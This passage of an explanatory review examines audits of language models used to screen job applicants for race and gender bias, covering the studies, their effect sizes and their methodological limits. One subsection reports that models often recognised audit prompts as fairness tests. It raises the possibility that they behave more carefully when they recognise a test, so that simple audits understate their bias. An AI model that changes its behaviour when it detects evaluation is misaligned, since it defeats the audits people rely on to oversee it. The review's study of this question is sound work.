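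The gap between degrees also depends on the reference profile, and the numbers are larger. Among otherwise ideal candidates, those with a bachelor's degree scored nearly 0.10 points lower, but across all profiles the gap was only 0.06. The model penalised bachelor's graduates less for several other weaknesses, including missing experience (by 0.066) and a preference for remote work (by 0.043).

### Hundredths of a point

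The largest gap in the table, 0.094 points, is about 7% of a standard deviation. Hoffmann and colleagues write that the model applies "fundamentally different evaluation criteria" to different groups. That description seems too strong for penalties that differ by 3% for experience and 6% for a lack of projects. The largest proportional difference they report for Arab men is 12.5%, for the missing badge, where the penalty itself is small.

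Still, a small average difference can come from large changes for a few people. If the model scored in whole points, an average difference of 0.068 could mean that about seven in every hundred Arab men without projects lost a full point and the others lost nothing. If it scored in half points, about fourteen in a hundred could have lost half a point. The paper doesn't report how the differences were distributed, which an employer who applies a cutoff would need to know.

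### Could the differences be noise?

The model gave nearly the same answer every time, so there is little doubt about how it responded to these particular texts. It is less clear whether it would respond the same way to other names, jobs and prompts.

Hoffmann and colleagues treat a difference as significant if it passes a test at the 95% level. The attributes in the experiment allow 17 slope differences for each group, or 34 for women and Arab men together. If the model treated everyone alike, one or two of these would probably pass by chance. The paper describes no correction for testing so many at once, but it discusses about a dozen differences for the two groups. That is more than chance should produce if they all pass the test and the standard errors are right.

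The standard errors may well be too small. The researchers clustered them by brief because scores for the same brief tend to move together. This method needs a fairly large number of clusters to be reliable, and with only 16 it typically understates the uncertainty. The largest differences might survive a stricter test, but the published text doesn't give enough detail to check. Many of the smaller ones, such as the 0.011 for Arab men with bachelor's degrees, deserve little weight.

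The 16 clusters are also all versions of one job, and adding more profiles can't compensate for that. By contrast, Gao and colleagues used about 6,000 real job postings in their later audit.

The choice of names could also have affected the results. The paper doesn't list the freelancers' first names or give the number used for each group. If a single name stood for all Arab men, a quirk in the model's response to that name would look like a difference between groups. Gao and colleagues reduced this risk by drawing names at random from long lists used in earlier field experiments. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one model with one prompt, and that results may differ in languages that mark gender less openly than French.

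### Ranking, copywriting and remote work

Recruiters often compare candidates side by side, so the researchers also gave the model random groups of three profiles and asked it to rank them. Skills became by far the most influential attribute, while experience and reputation lost much of their influence. Women's names, Arab names, education, and the past employer's size and industry all gained influence. The researchers think that a name has little effect on a score given in isolation but can decide which of several similar candidates ranks higher. They warn that ranking may amplify biases that look negligible in scores.

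This is a reasonable worry, but the test is preliminary. The researchers measured each attribute's weight as its share of the total, ignoring whether its effect was positive or negative. A name's share can rise because other attributes matter less, and you can't tell from a larger share whether the name helped or hurt. Most random groups of three also contain obvious differences in experience or skills, so they are a poor test of what happens when candidates are nearly equal. The paper also repeats the scoring prompt where the ranking prompt should be, so the exact ranking instruction is unknown.

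The other extension replaced the developers with copywriters who specialise in search engines, an occupation in which most of the platform's freelancers are women. The deductions were similar, except that the one for lacking the right skill was much larger. But women now scored significantly lower than European men on average, and Arab men scored slightly higher. The researchers describe the gender bias as slight and give no figure for it in the text.

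The copywriting result bears more directly on discrimination against women than anything in the main experiment. It is an ordinary difference in average scores, which an audit of averages would have caught. It also means that the finding of no average penalty for women applies only to developers. The paper's conclusion omits this limit when it reports "little to no evidence" of discrimination in average scores.

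Among developers, women and Arab men received slightly lower scores on average when the client allowed remote work. The model also put more weight on skills, experience and reputation for those projects. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that distance makes a client less certain about a freelancer and leaves more room for prejudice. The recruiter's sex made no significant difference.

### Does amplification follow?

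According to the paper's conclusion, penalties are more severe for minority candidates with weaker signals, such as lower reputation or a partial skill match. The results support this for reputation among Arab men. But the model was more tolerant of skill mismatches from Arab men, and the discussion of women mentions no difference in skills. The results report harsher treatment of skill mismatches only for bachelor's graduates (by 0.016 for close substitutes and 0.014 for distant skills), and the conclusion may reflect a mix-up between these graduates and the demographic minorities.

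Many of the differences favour the minority group. Missing experience drew the largest deduction in the experiment, but the deduction was smaller for both women and Arab men. If these groups have less experience than European men in the real market, the smaller deduction would narrow the gap.

The paper doesn't report how common each weakness is among real freelancers. Two invented pools illustrate how much this matters. Both include only the baseline difference and the differences for experience and projects, with European men's penalties as the common standard.

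| | Pool A | Pool B |
|---|---|---|
| Short of experience (European / Arab men) | 30% / 40% | 50% / 60% |
| No projects (European / Arab men) | 30% / 40% | 10% / 20% |
| Composition gap | 0.344 | 0.344 |
| Standards gap | +0.025 | −0.003 |

The different standards widen the gap by about 7% in pool A and narrow it by less than 1% in pool B. In both pools, most of the inequality comes from deductions that apply to everybody. An employer who wanted to reduce it would achieve much more by reconsidering whether freelancers with no projects on the platform should lose 1.2 points than by making that penalty equal for all groups.

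The experiment has no human baseline either. Hoffmann and colleagues propose a follow-up in which recruiters would know that the profiles were invented but would have a reason to answer honestly, because they would later receive recommendations of freelancers based on their stated preferences. Until someone runs that study, it remains possible that recruiters on Malt treat Arab men without a track record differently by more than a few hundredths of a point, in which case replacing the recruiters with the model would reduce inequality.

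The researchers did not follow anyone through to a shortlist, a contract or a payment. The harsher penalty for having no projects is the most plausible starting point for growing inequality, because a freelancer needs a first project to build a reputation. But the experiment used invented people at a single moment, so it could not measure whether inequality grew.

The scores could still influence real clients indirectly. In *An Efficient Long-Context Ranking Architecture With Calibrated LLM Distillation* (2026), Jouanneau, Jouffroy and Palyart, who also work at Malt, trained a small, fast model to imitate Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores, because running the large model on thousands of freelancers for every brief would be too slow and expensive. The small model could reproduce any difference in Gemini's standards when it ranks freelancers. That difference might not match the one in the experiment,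 because they asked Gemini to score how well a freelancer's skills and experience suited the job, not how likely a client was to hire them.

Jouanneau and colleagues also made what they call a preliminary assessment of gender bias. They compared the small model's recall, the share of relevant freelancers it identifies as relevant, for women and men. Recall differed by 0.005 when historical records defined who was relevant and by 0.010 when Gemini's scores did. The check compares group averages, so it would miss penalties that cancel out. The second comparison also can't detect bias in Gemini's scores, because it uses them to define who is relevant.

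On June 1, 2026, Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues tested, and recommended newer models. Nobody can now rerun the experiment on it, but the same profiles and briefs would work with any of its successors.

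## Do language models favour or penalise groups on average?

The near-zero average gap that Hoffmann and colleagues found among developers is fairly typical of recent models. Most newer audits report either no average gap or a small one in favour of women and Black applicants. Results for earlier models are less consistent, and several of those models penalised Black men. Results also depend heavily on how researchers put the question. A model can look neutral when it scores one résumé at a time and still favour women when it has to choose between two.

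### Early audits

A screener can shortlist résumés with an embedding model instead of asking a model for a verdict. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and the screener picks the résumés whose numbers are closest to the job description's. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three such models, all variants of the open model Mistral-7B. They put different names on 554 résumés from nine occupations, selected the 10% closest to each of 571 job descriptions, and checked whether each group got its share of the places.

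Three models and nine occupations gave 27 tests. White names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. Men's names had an advantage in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. White men's names were preferred to Black men's in every test. These percentages are shares of tests rather than applicants, so they show how often a preference was detectable, not how large it was.

The White names in these tests were also about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black names. Wilson and Caliskan chose that ratio because White Americans outnumber Black Americans by about as much. When they used White names only as common as the Black ones, the result reversed, with Black names ahead in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. The models may have been responding largely to how familiar a name was. A Black applicant with an unusual name loses out whatever the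 cause, but the 85.1% figure is not a reliable guide to the effect of race with a different list of names.

An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés for 20 entry-level jobs on a scale from 0 to 100. They drew the experience, education and skills at random from real-world distributions. This table compares each group with White men who had similar résumés:

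| Group | Difference in score | Difference in chance of scoring at least 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.379 | +1.7 percentage points |
| White women | +0.223 | +1.4 percentage points |
| Black men | −0.303 | −1.4 percentage points |

About 35% of all applicants scored at least 80. GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so an average penalty of 0.3 points could mean that 6% of Black men lost five points and the rest lost nothing.

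GPT-3.5 scored Black women 0.16 points above White women and Black men 0.30 points below White men. These gaps partly cancelled out, so the overall gap between Black and White applicants was only 0.07 points. An audit that compared the races without separating men from women would have found only this smaller gap.

In the published version of the study (2025), An and colleagues added GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and estimated the differences in the chance of being hired at roughly one to three percentage points. In their VoxDev summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), the researchers report that all five models gave women higher scores and most gave Black men lower ones. They also estimate that biases like GPT-3.5's could affect about 820,000 White women, 190,000 Black women and 150,000 Black men in the United States. That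 calculation applies one model's results at one cutoff to the national labour force, so it gives only a sense of scale.

### From favouring White names to favouring Black names

Gao and colleagues ran the largest comparison across models. Each of 14 models judged 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except that one had a Black name and the other a White name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, advanced White candidates 2.12 percentage points more often. None of the 13 models from 2024 onwards significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. (For two of the nine, Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast, the gap is no longer significant after a correction for testing 14 models.)

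The gender gaps moved in the same direction. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Of the 12 newer models with results for gender, ten favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and two showed no gap. The table gives both gaps for five of the models, in percentage points. Positive numbers mean that the model favoured White or male names.

| Model | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
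| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal across model generations. The evidence is strong that newer models no longer favour White names, but the evidence that older models in general did favour them comes from the only model in the study that dates from before 2024. Release date also doesn't explain all the differences between models. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B both came out in 2024, but the smaller one favoured Black names by 3.01 points while the larger one showed practically no gap.

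A likely cause of the change is post-training, the stage in which developers adjust a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers first overcorrected and then came closer to neutrality. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues also found a slight tilt towards women and non-White candidates in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), and they too suspect post-training. Both explanations are hypotheses. Comparing the same model before and after post-training would test them directly.

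### A reversed gap

GPT-3.5-turbo's racial gap is about the same size as the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues measured among large US employers. Most of the newer models' gaps are smaller and favour Black applicants. Suppose an employer's recruiters contact 25 of every 100 White applicants and 23 of every 100 Black applicants, and the employer replaces them with a model that advances 24 White applicants and 25 Black applicants. The gap changes from two points in favour of White applicants to one point in favour of Black applicants. This doesn't amplify the old inequality, and it might offset some of the discrimination that Black applicants face elsewhere.

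A reversed gap, which favours Black applicants over White ones, is still unequal treatment. Some White applicants would miss out because of their names, as some Black applicants did before. Gao and colleagues consider neither gap acceptable in a screener. The reversed gap can also be larger than the one it replaces, as it would be with Llama-3.1-8B.

Human employers showed almost no average gap between men and women, so a model that favours women by 5.80 points, as Claude 3 Haiku did, would create one. That preference would reduce the gender imbalance in occupations that men dominate and increase it in those where women already get most of the jobs.

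### Five recent models and no detectable gap

For *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five current models: Kimi K3, Qwen3.5-397B, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The requests covered hiring, lending and medical triage, with 12 invented applications in each. Each application appeared under each of 40 names, five for each combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two genders. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, answered yes or no, and ranked applications in groups of four with ties allowed.

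The researchers planned 36 comparisons between groups before collecting any data, and none was significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. In hiring, the models shortlisted 56% of candidates. The gap between Black and White candidates was 0.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval that excludes any gap above half a point. Black applicants received slightly higher ratings, by 0.047 points, and the difference was positive in four of the five models. Vohra and Ravikiran treat this difference as too weak to count as a finding, though they acknowledge that a reader could see it as a small, consistent advantage.

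A null result means little if the test couldn't have detected a gap. To check whether theirs could, the researchers planted artificial disparities of known size in the triage rankings and ran the same analysis. It estimated a planted gap of 0.50 rank positions at 0.48. It estimated a planted gap of 0.10 at 0.08, but couldn't distinguish that from zero. The method was reliable for gaps of about a quarter of a position or more, so it would have detected a large gap but could have missed a small one.

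Vohra and Ravikiran's better evidence comes from equivalence tests, which show whether the data can rule out a gap of a particular size, rather than whether the gap differs from zero. They took the sizes from Lukk's earlier study of charitable aid, in which models favoured minority applicants when rating them singly but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. The largest disparities of interest in that study were 0.090 rating points and 0.067 rank positions. Vohra and Ravikiran could exclude a rating gap above 0.084 points. After adding 12,000 more candidate placements to the hiring rankings, they could also exclude a ranking penalty above 0.052 positions in hiring. They could only exclude ranking penalties above 0.132 positions for lending and 0.232 for triage, so a penalty as large as the one in the aid study might exist in those two areas.

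These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Gao and colleagues, who found that Qwen3.5-397B, a model in both studies, favoured Black names by 1.04 points. Vohra and Ravikiran pooled five models, although an employer uses only one. If one of the five favoured Black applicants by a point and the others were neutral, the pooled gap would be only 0.2 points, too small for their audit to detect.

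### Choosing between two candidates

*Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) gave 22 models a job description and two CVs for the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked which candidate was more qualified. Each model then saw the same two CVs with the names swapped. Across 70 professions and about 30,700 decisions, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and all 22 significantly favoured women. Adding a line stating each candidate's gender raised the figure to 58.9%. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and alternated which label stood for the man, the gap disappeared.

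Rozado also had the models score the same CVs one at a time, from 1 to 10. Women scored higher by a negligible 0.09 standard deviations, and no single model showed a significant difference. Yet if the paired choices were real decisions, men's impact ratio would be 0.76, below the 0.8 required by the four-fifths rule. As Hoffmann and colleagues suspected, a preference too small to matter in a score can decide a choice between similar candidates. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which showed no average gender gap among Malt's developers, was among the 22 models and did favour women when it had to pick one of two candidates.

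The gender effect was smaller than the effect of the order in which the CVs appeared. The models in Rozado's study chose the first candidate 63.5% of the time. In *Fragile preferences*, a study of order effects, the candidate in a model's preferred position won most of the time, even against a candidate of the other gender:

| Model | Two candidates of the same gender | A man and a woman |
|---|---|---|
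| GPT-4o-mini | 93.6% | 92.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 87.6% | 84.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 89.2% | 72.3% |

GPT-4o-mini chose women 54.8% of the time, so its preference for women was real but rarely strong enough to overcome the order.

Some models favour the first candidate listed and others the last. The four models in *Can AI Judge You?* favoured whichever résumé came last. Two of them, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, picked the stronger of two résumés less than half the time when it came first. Among the five models Vohra and Ravikiran tested, the first-listed candidate gained 0.11 rank positions. Measured in standard deviations, that is about twice the largest demographic effect in the same rankings, although the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant.

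A preference for one position is not discrimination in itself, and a screener can largely remove it by running each comparison in both orders. But real lists are seldom in random order. If software sorts applicants by an earlier score and the model then favours those at the top, any gap between groups in that score carries over and may grow.

The order of the résumés can also distort an audit's results. In *FAIRE*, Wen, Patil and colleagues (2025) asked five models to rank pairs of résumés, one from a man and one from a woman. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave men an average rank of 1.11 and women 1.89, so it put the man first in about 89% of the pairs. The two résumés in each pair came from different people, so a difference in quality or a fixed order could have produced a gap that large. Rozado ruled out both explanations by swapping the names on the same two CVs, and found that the same model favoured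 women.

FAIRE also reports that when GPT-4o-mini scored résumés individually, the averages for five racial groups were within 0.05 points of each other, and Native American résumés tied for the highest. When it ranked five résumés together, Native American candidates came last, with an average rank of 4.3, and Black candidates came first, with 1.7. Again, the order or choice of résumés may account for some of this.

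### Scores and yes-or-no decisions

A yes-or-no answer can hide differences that a score reveals. *Can AI Judge You?* measured this for qualifications, not demographic groups. The researchers removed required qualifications from résumés for 14 jobs and tested whether the three requirements for each job carried equal weight. The weights differed detectably in 39 of 56 combinations of job and model when the models gave scores from 0 to 100, but in only 15 when they made yes-or-no decisions. For qualifications that were preferred but not required, the number fell from 27 to 1.

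For one software job, for example, MiniMax-M3 gave the basic résumé an average score of 72.0 and a version missing three required qualifications 59.5, but it shortlisted both every time. Both scores were apparently above the model's threshold for shortlisting, so a group penalty of a few points would not have shown up in those decisions. A penalty that small can change the decision when a résumé scores near the threshold.

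The same researchers also tested 400 first names typical of White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and South Asian men and women. They found no significant differences between the groups' scores in three of the four models. In the fourth, Nemotron-3-Ultra, they found 29, including the seven-point gap between Hispanic men and South Asian women for the orthopaedic surgeon's résumé. They point out that a lack of significant differences doesn't prove that the other three models are neutral.

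The difference in format might help explain the most puzzling conflict between audits. GPT-3.5 favoured women when An and colleagues asked for scores, but favoured men when Gao and colleagues asked for a yes or no. The studies also used different résumés, names, job postings and possibly versions of the model, so we can't tell which difference mattered. They disagree about newer models too. An and colleagues found that most of their models penalised Black men, while Gao and colleagues found no model after 2023 that penalised Black applicants. Part of this disagreement may be only apparent, because Gao and colleagues report the racial gap for men and women together, which can hide a penalty for Black men if the model favours Black women.

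### Wording and realistic detail

Audits usually give the model much less information than an employer would. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found almost no bias in several leading models when they used simple prompts that told the model not to discriminate. They then kept that instruction but added details such as the company's name, its location or a description of its culture from its careers page, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps in interview rates of up to 12% appeared, always in favour of Black and female candidates.

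The demand for the top 10% might work partly by raising the model's threshold, which changes which candidates are near it. That can't be the whole explanation, because a description of company culture doesn't obviously make a job harder to get.

Removing names didn't fully remove bias. Karvonen and Marks linked anonymous résumés to either a historically Black college, such as Morehouse, or a mostly White one of similar standing, and this alone produced a bias. To check that race was responsible, they used a separate set of texts to find the pattern in the model's internal activity that distinguished Black from White candidates. They then shifted the model's activity to the midpoint between the two groups as it processed each résumé. This greatly reduced the bias from colleges, and across all their tests it usually brought gaps below 1%. Employers can only do this with models whose internal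 workings they can access.

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) used Japanese prompts and Japanese-style résumés. Five models favoured women, and here too, telling them to ignore name and gender did not remove the bias. The bias towards women is therefore not specific to English or to Western résumés.

By contrast, Vohra and Ravikiran found that rewording made no difference, though they tested only two paraphrases of a short prompt, a much smaller change than adding a company and its culture. Rewording at first appeared to hurt Black applicants by 0.32 points, but in that part of the experiment the Black names were on weaker applications than the White names. When they compared the same applications, the effect was 0.01 points. Audits that test only a subset of names and résumés can produce the same kind of false result. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends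 using several different questions, because no single one reliably reveals a model's biases.

### Models that recognise the test

When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models requests they had been given earlier and asked what the requests were for, the models called comparisons of one application under four names a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. The models also tied all four candidates every time. This doesn't show that they noticed the test and hid a preference, because they also tied the candidates every time when the only difference was a hobby or a neighbourhood. A tie between identical applications therefore doesn't show whether a model treats races differently.

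For this reason, the ranking results come from disguised comparisons, in which the four applications differed in quality and the researchers rotated the names among them. The models identified these as tests on their own only 2% of the time. When given a multiple-choice question, they labelled 70% of them fairness tests, but they also gave that label to 74% of comparisons with no demographic contrast, so the question seems to have suggested the answer.

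If models behave more carefully when they recognise a test, simple audits will understate their bias. That would fit what Karvonen and Marks found when they made their prompts more realistic. But the disguised rankings showed no demographic gap either, so recognition can't be the only reason some audits find none.

### What a zero average leaves open

An average near zero rules out a large penalty applied to every member of a group, but differences in slope between groups can still cancel out in the average. A larger sample makes the average more precise but doesn't reveal these differences.

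The paired decisions that Gao and colleagues collected could contain such differences. Every newer model, including those with no significant gap, gave the two candidates different answers in at least 547 pairs. Llama-3.1-8B did so in 3,643 pairs. Its gap of 3.01 points implies that it advanced only the Black candidate in about 2,180 of them and only the White candidate in about 1,460. Some of these different answers may come from quirks in how a model responds to particular names. Others could reflect different standards, for example if the White candidates did better mainly on profiles with weaker work histories. Sorting the pairs by the content of the profiles would help distinguish these explanations.

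The gaps are also small, which makes them hard to detect. The largest gap between otherwise identical Arab and European men in the Malt study was about 7% of a standard deviation. Vohra and Ravikiran's 95% interval for the average difference in ratings between Black and White applicants extends to the same 7%. Their data can therefore barely rule out a gap that large across all applications, and a gap confined to one kind of application would be much harder to detect.

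*Can AI Judge You?* includes a test with Indian surnames that comes close to showing a slope difference. Surnames typical of the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups with special protection under India's constitution, had no significant average effect. But GPT-OSS-120B gave "Pooja Nadar", a name from the protected category, and "Pooja Duraisamy", from the comparison group, 85 points each for a complete software résumé. When two qualifications were missing, it gave them 55 and 78 respectively. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave "Rahul Damor" and "Rahul Tiwari" 72 each for a complete surgeon's résumé, but 30 and 70 respectively for a weaker one. The researchers chose these cases after seeing the results, and also found one in which the name from the protected category lost far fewer points. The differences may therefore be due to the individual names rather than the groups. An auditor would have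 to compare the loss of points across all the names in each group to find out.

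## What do audits find beneath the averages?

When auditors sort their results by job or qualification, they can find several kinds of unequal treatment behind an average gap of zero. A screener might have slope differences, like the small ones in the Malt study. It might have a level difference that changes sign between jobs, so that it prefers men for one and women for another. Or it might be unstable, so that changing the name changes the result in an unpredictable direction.

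An auditor can tell these apart by changing the names on many résumés and seeing which results change. If women gain on résumés with one weakness and lose on résumés with another, the screener has different slopes. If they gain in some occupations and lose in others whatever their qualifications, the level difference changes sign between occupations. Changes that follow neither pattern and don't recur with other names from the same group are instability.

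### A gender gap that depends on the occupation

In November 2026, researchers at Bocconi University in Milan published *Automating inequality?* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). They tested six models: Claude Opus 4.6, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.1, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek 3.2. Antipov (2026) describes the design in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, an article for the Russian news site SecurityLab. The models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 US occupations, or 60 per model for each occupation. The researchers changed only the applicant's gender in the instructions. The models then rated how suitable each applicant was and recommended a salary.

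| Women's share of the occupation | Women's score compared with men's |
|---|---|
| Up to 10% | about 2.7% lower |
| Over 80% | about 2.7% higher |
| All 98 occupations together | almost the same |

This is a level difference that changes sign across occupations. In a regression it would appear as an interaction between gender and occupation, which has the same mathematical form as a slope difference, but occupation is an attribute of the job and not of the applicant. So an employer who audits the screener for one job, using identical applications under men's and women's names, can find the gap by comparing averages. A vendor who pools the results for every job it serves will probably miss it.

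The pooled average also depends on which occupations are tested. If an auditor tested two male-dominated occupations for every female-dominated one, with the gaps in the table, women would average 0.9% below men. Reversing the proportions would put them 0.9% ahead, with no change in the model. Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, argues in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) that this explains why earlier studies contradicted one another. It could well explain some of the conflict, but it doesn't easily explain why every model in Rozado's study favoured women.

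The Malt study doesn't fit the pattern either. Women had no average penalty among its mostly male developers but scored lower among its mostly female copywriters, which is nearly the reverse of the PNAS result. The two experiments differ in language, model, type of work and how they signalled gender, so both results could hold in their own settings. But an employer can't assume a screener will favour whichever gender already dominates the job.

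A 2.7% gap in scores can produce a larger gap in selection. The Bocconi researchers simulated a first round of screening and found that in occupations where women hold fewer than 10% of the jobs, women were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass. A gap of that size matters more when the employer is more selective. If half of the men passed, women's impact ratio would be about 0.90. If only 20% of the men passed and the gap stayed the same, the ratio would be 0.76, which fails the four-fifths rule.

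Penalising whichever gender is in the minority would help keep men and women in separate occupations, but the experiment did not compare the models with human recruiters.

### How writing and screening add up

The models treated men and women differently in both writing and screening. They more often emphasised friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties that seldom lead to promotion when writing for women. In screening, they could score the same document differently after researchers changed the stated gender. According to Antipov, both the wording and the stated gender affected the result.

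In a hypothetical example, a model writes résumés for a man and a woman from the same instructions, and his scores 80 while hers scores 78. When a researcher changes the woman's stated gender to male and leaves the rest of the text alone, her résumé's score rises to 79. One point of the gap therefore comes from the screening and the other from the wording.

The screening produces a standards gap, and the wording produces a composition gap. A composition gap usually reflects differences in what people have done, but these applicants started out the same, and the writing software created the difference.

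An earlier version of the research, *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (Elass, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024), found that the two effects reinforce each other, with the bias against women growing when models both produced and screened the applications. *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* also reported that the models discriminated against women, especially in male-dominated or highly unequal occupations. Two years later, with newer models, the average screening gap was close to zero. That agrees with the shift between model generations that Gao and colleagues found, although the two versions may differ in more than the models used.

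The breakdown by occupation is more convincing if it was planned, because researchers who divide their data in enough ways will eventually find a striking pattern. Elass (2024) registered the experiment in May 2024 under the same title, with 45,000 CVs planned and three conditions in which the model would be told that the applicant was a woman, that he was a man, or nothing about gender. The public part of the registration lists gender differences in the CVs and in screening rates as the main outcomes. It mentions "various occupations" but no comparison between male-dominated and female-dominated ones, though the part that isn't public may include one. The 2024 version had already reported a stronger bias in male-dominated occupations, so that half of the pattern has now appeared with two sets of models. There is less evidence for the advantage for women in female-dominated occupations.

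Having a model write the résumé probably has a smaller effect for real applicants than in the main experiment. When the researchers gave the models detailed information about an applicant's education and experience, the résumés they wrote for men and women became more alike. Someone who asks a chatbot to improve an existing CV supplies this kind of detail, so the model has less to invent. The extra information didn't remove the bias in screening, however.

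### Pay recommendations and attempts at correction

When given the applicant's gender, the models recommended salaries 1.6% lower for women than for comparable men, or about $79 a month less on a salary of $5,000. In occupations with especially large pay gaps, the difference could reach about $186 a month. An audit of averages would detect this gap because it doesn't average out to zero, although its size varies by occupation.

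Carrasco Farré points out that 1.6% is far below the actual pay gap between men and women. But the actual gap also reflects differences in occupation, hours and experience, while the applicants in the experiment were comparable by design. The 1.6% therefore corresponds only to the part of the gap that comes from treating comparable people differently. A woman could be disadvantaged twice if she uses a model to decide how much to ask for and the employer then uses one to set the offer.

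Real applications seldom state the applicant's gender, so the researchers also used names to signal it. Five of the six models still recommended less for women in occupations with large pay gaps, but GPT-5.4 did the opposite. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) also notes that names and explicit statements didn't always produce the same pattern. The headline figures may therefore not hold for ordinary CVs.

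Asking the models to be gender-neutral changed almost nothing. Carrasco Farré reports that telling them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, over seven times the penalty women faced in the most male-dominated occupations. Their scores rose in every kind of occupation, including those in which women were already ahead. Giving the same instruction for all jobs is therefore a poor remedy, because the gap favours men in some occupations and women in others.

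### Candidates whose ranking is known

Castleman and colleagues constructed résumé pairs with a known correct ranking, so the pairs can show whose score was wrong, which a gap between groups can't. They collected 186 job descriptions in 25 categories and extracted the required and preferred qualifications from each. From these they generated a basic résumé with exactly the required qualifications. They removed one to three of these to make a weaker candidate, and added one to three preferred qualifications to make a stronger one. For pairs that should tie, they reworded the basic résumé without changing its qualifications.

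They then added signals that each candidate was Black or White and a man or a woman. Some signals were names, and others were explicit, such as an award from a professional association for a particular group. A model could pick either candidate or neither.

The table shows how well each model ranked the candidates. Ranges cover résumés generated by Claude Sonnet 4 and by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last column covers only software engineering jobs.

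| Model | Picked the stronger candidate, one qualification apart | Picked the stronger candidate, three apart | Share of errors in which it picked the weaker one | Picked neither when candidates were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 7% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 10% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% | 6% | 99% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82% | 96–99% | 12% | 37% |
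| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73–84% | 95–99% | 16% | 75% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 91–95% | 6% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 65% | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 7% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 6% | 96% |

In most errors, the model chose neither candidate. Llama 3.3 70B did no better than a coin toss when one qualification separated the candidates, but it usually answered "neither" and rarely picked the weaker one. Llama 3.1 8B, however, picked the weaker candidate in most of its errors. These results probably overstate the models' accuracy somewhat. When Castleman and colleagues repeated the test with real résumés from a Reddit forum, the models picked the stronger software engineer 9 percentage points less often on average.

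The audit compared groups by over-assessment, which means treating a candidate as better than their qualifications justify. In an unequal pair, this means either picking the weaker candidate or calling the two equal. In these pairs, the models overrated candidates of different races and genders at similar rates, although White men were at a slight disadvantage. The difference was clearer in equal pairs with explicit signals, where the models wrongly picked White men over an equal candidate 14% of the time, compared with an average of 24% for the other groups.

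The equal pairs show a level difference in favour of women and Black candidates. The unequal pairs come closer to testing whether the bar differs by group, but they alone can't separate level from slope. Suppose a screener gives a Black woman one point more than an equally qualified White man, and a missing requirement lowers either candidate's score by five points. He leads by four points when she is the weaker candidate, and she leads by six when he is, so the screener should overrate her more often than him. If the missing requirement lowered her score by seven points but still lowered his by five, the stronger candidate would lead by six in both cases, and the screener would overrate the two equally often.

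So a harsher penalty for one group would produce both a preference for that group in equal pairs and similar error rates in unequal pairs. A simpler explanation is that the preference may be so weak that it matters only when nothing else separates the candidates. All the equal candidates in the study met every requirement, so testing pairs in which both candidates lack the same requirement could settle this. If the preference shrank or reversed in those pairs, that would be good evidence of the harsher penalty.

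When Castleman and colleagues removed the "neither" option, so that models had to choose between equal candidates, the models again picked White men least often. Differences between groups were negligible for GPT-5 but not for Claude Sonnet 4, the most accurate model in the table, so accuracy in ranking qualifications doesn't guarantee equal treatment. The differences shrank or reversed for one job, a business development role that required German, and Castleman and colleagues suspect the language requirement was the reason. This would be another level difference that changes sign with the job, but one unusual job is weak evidence.

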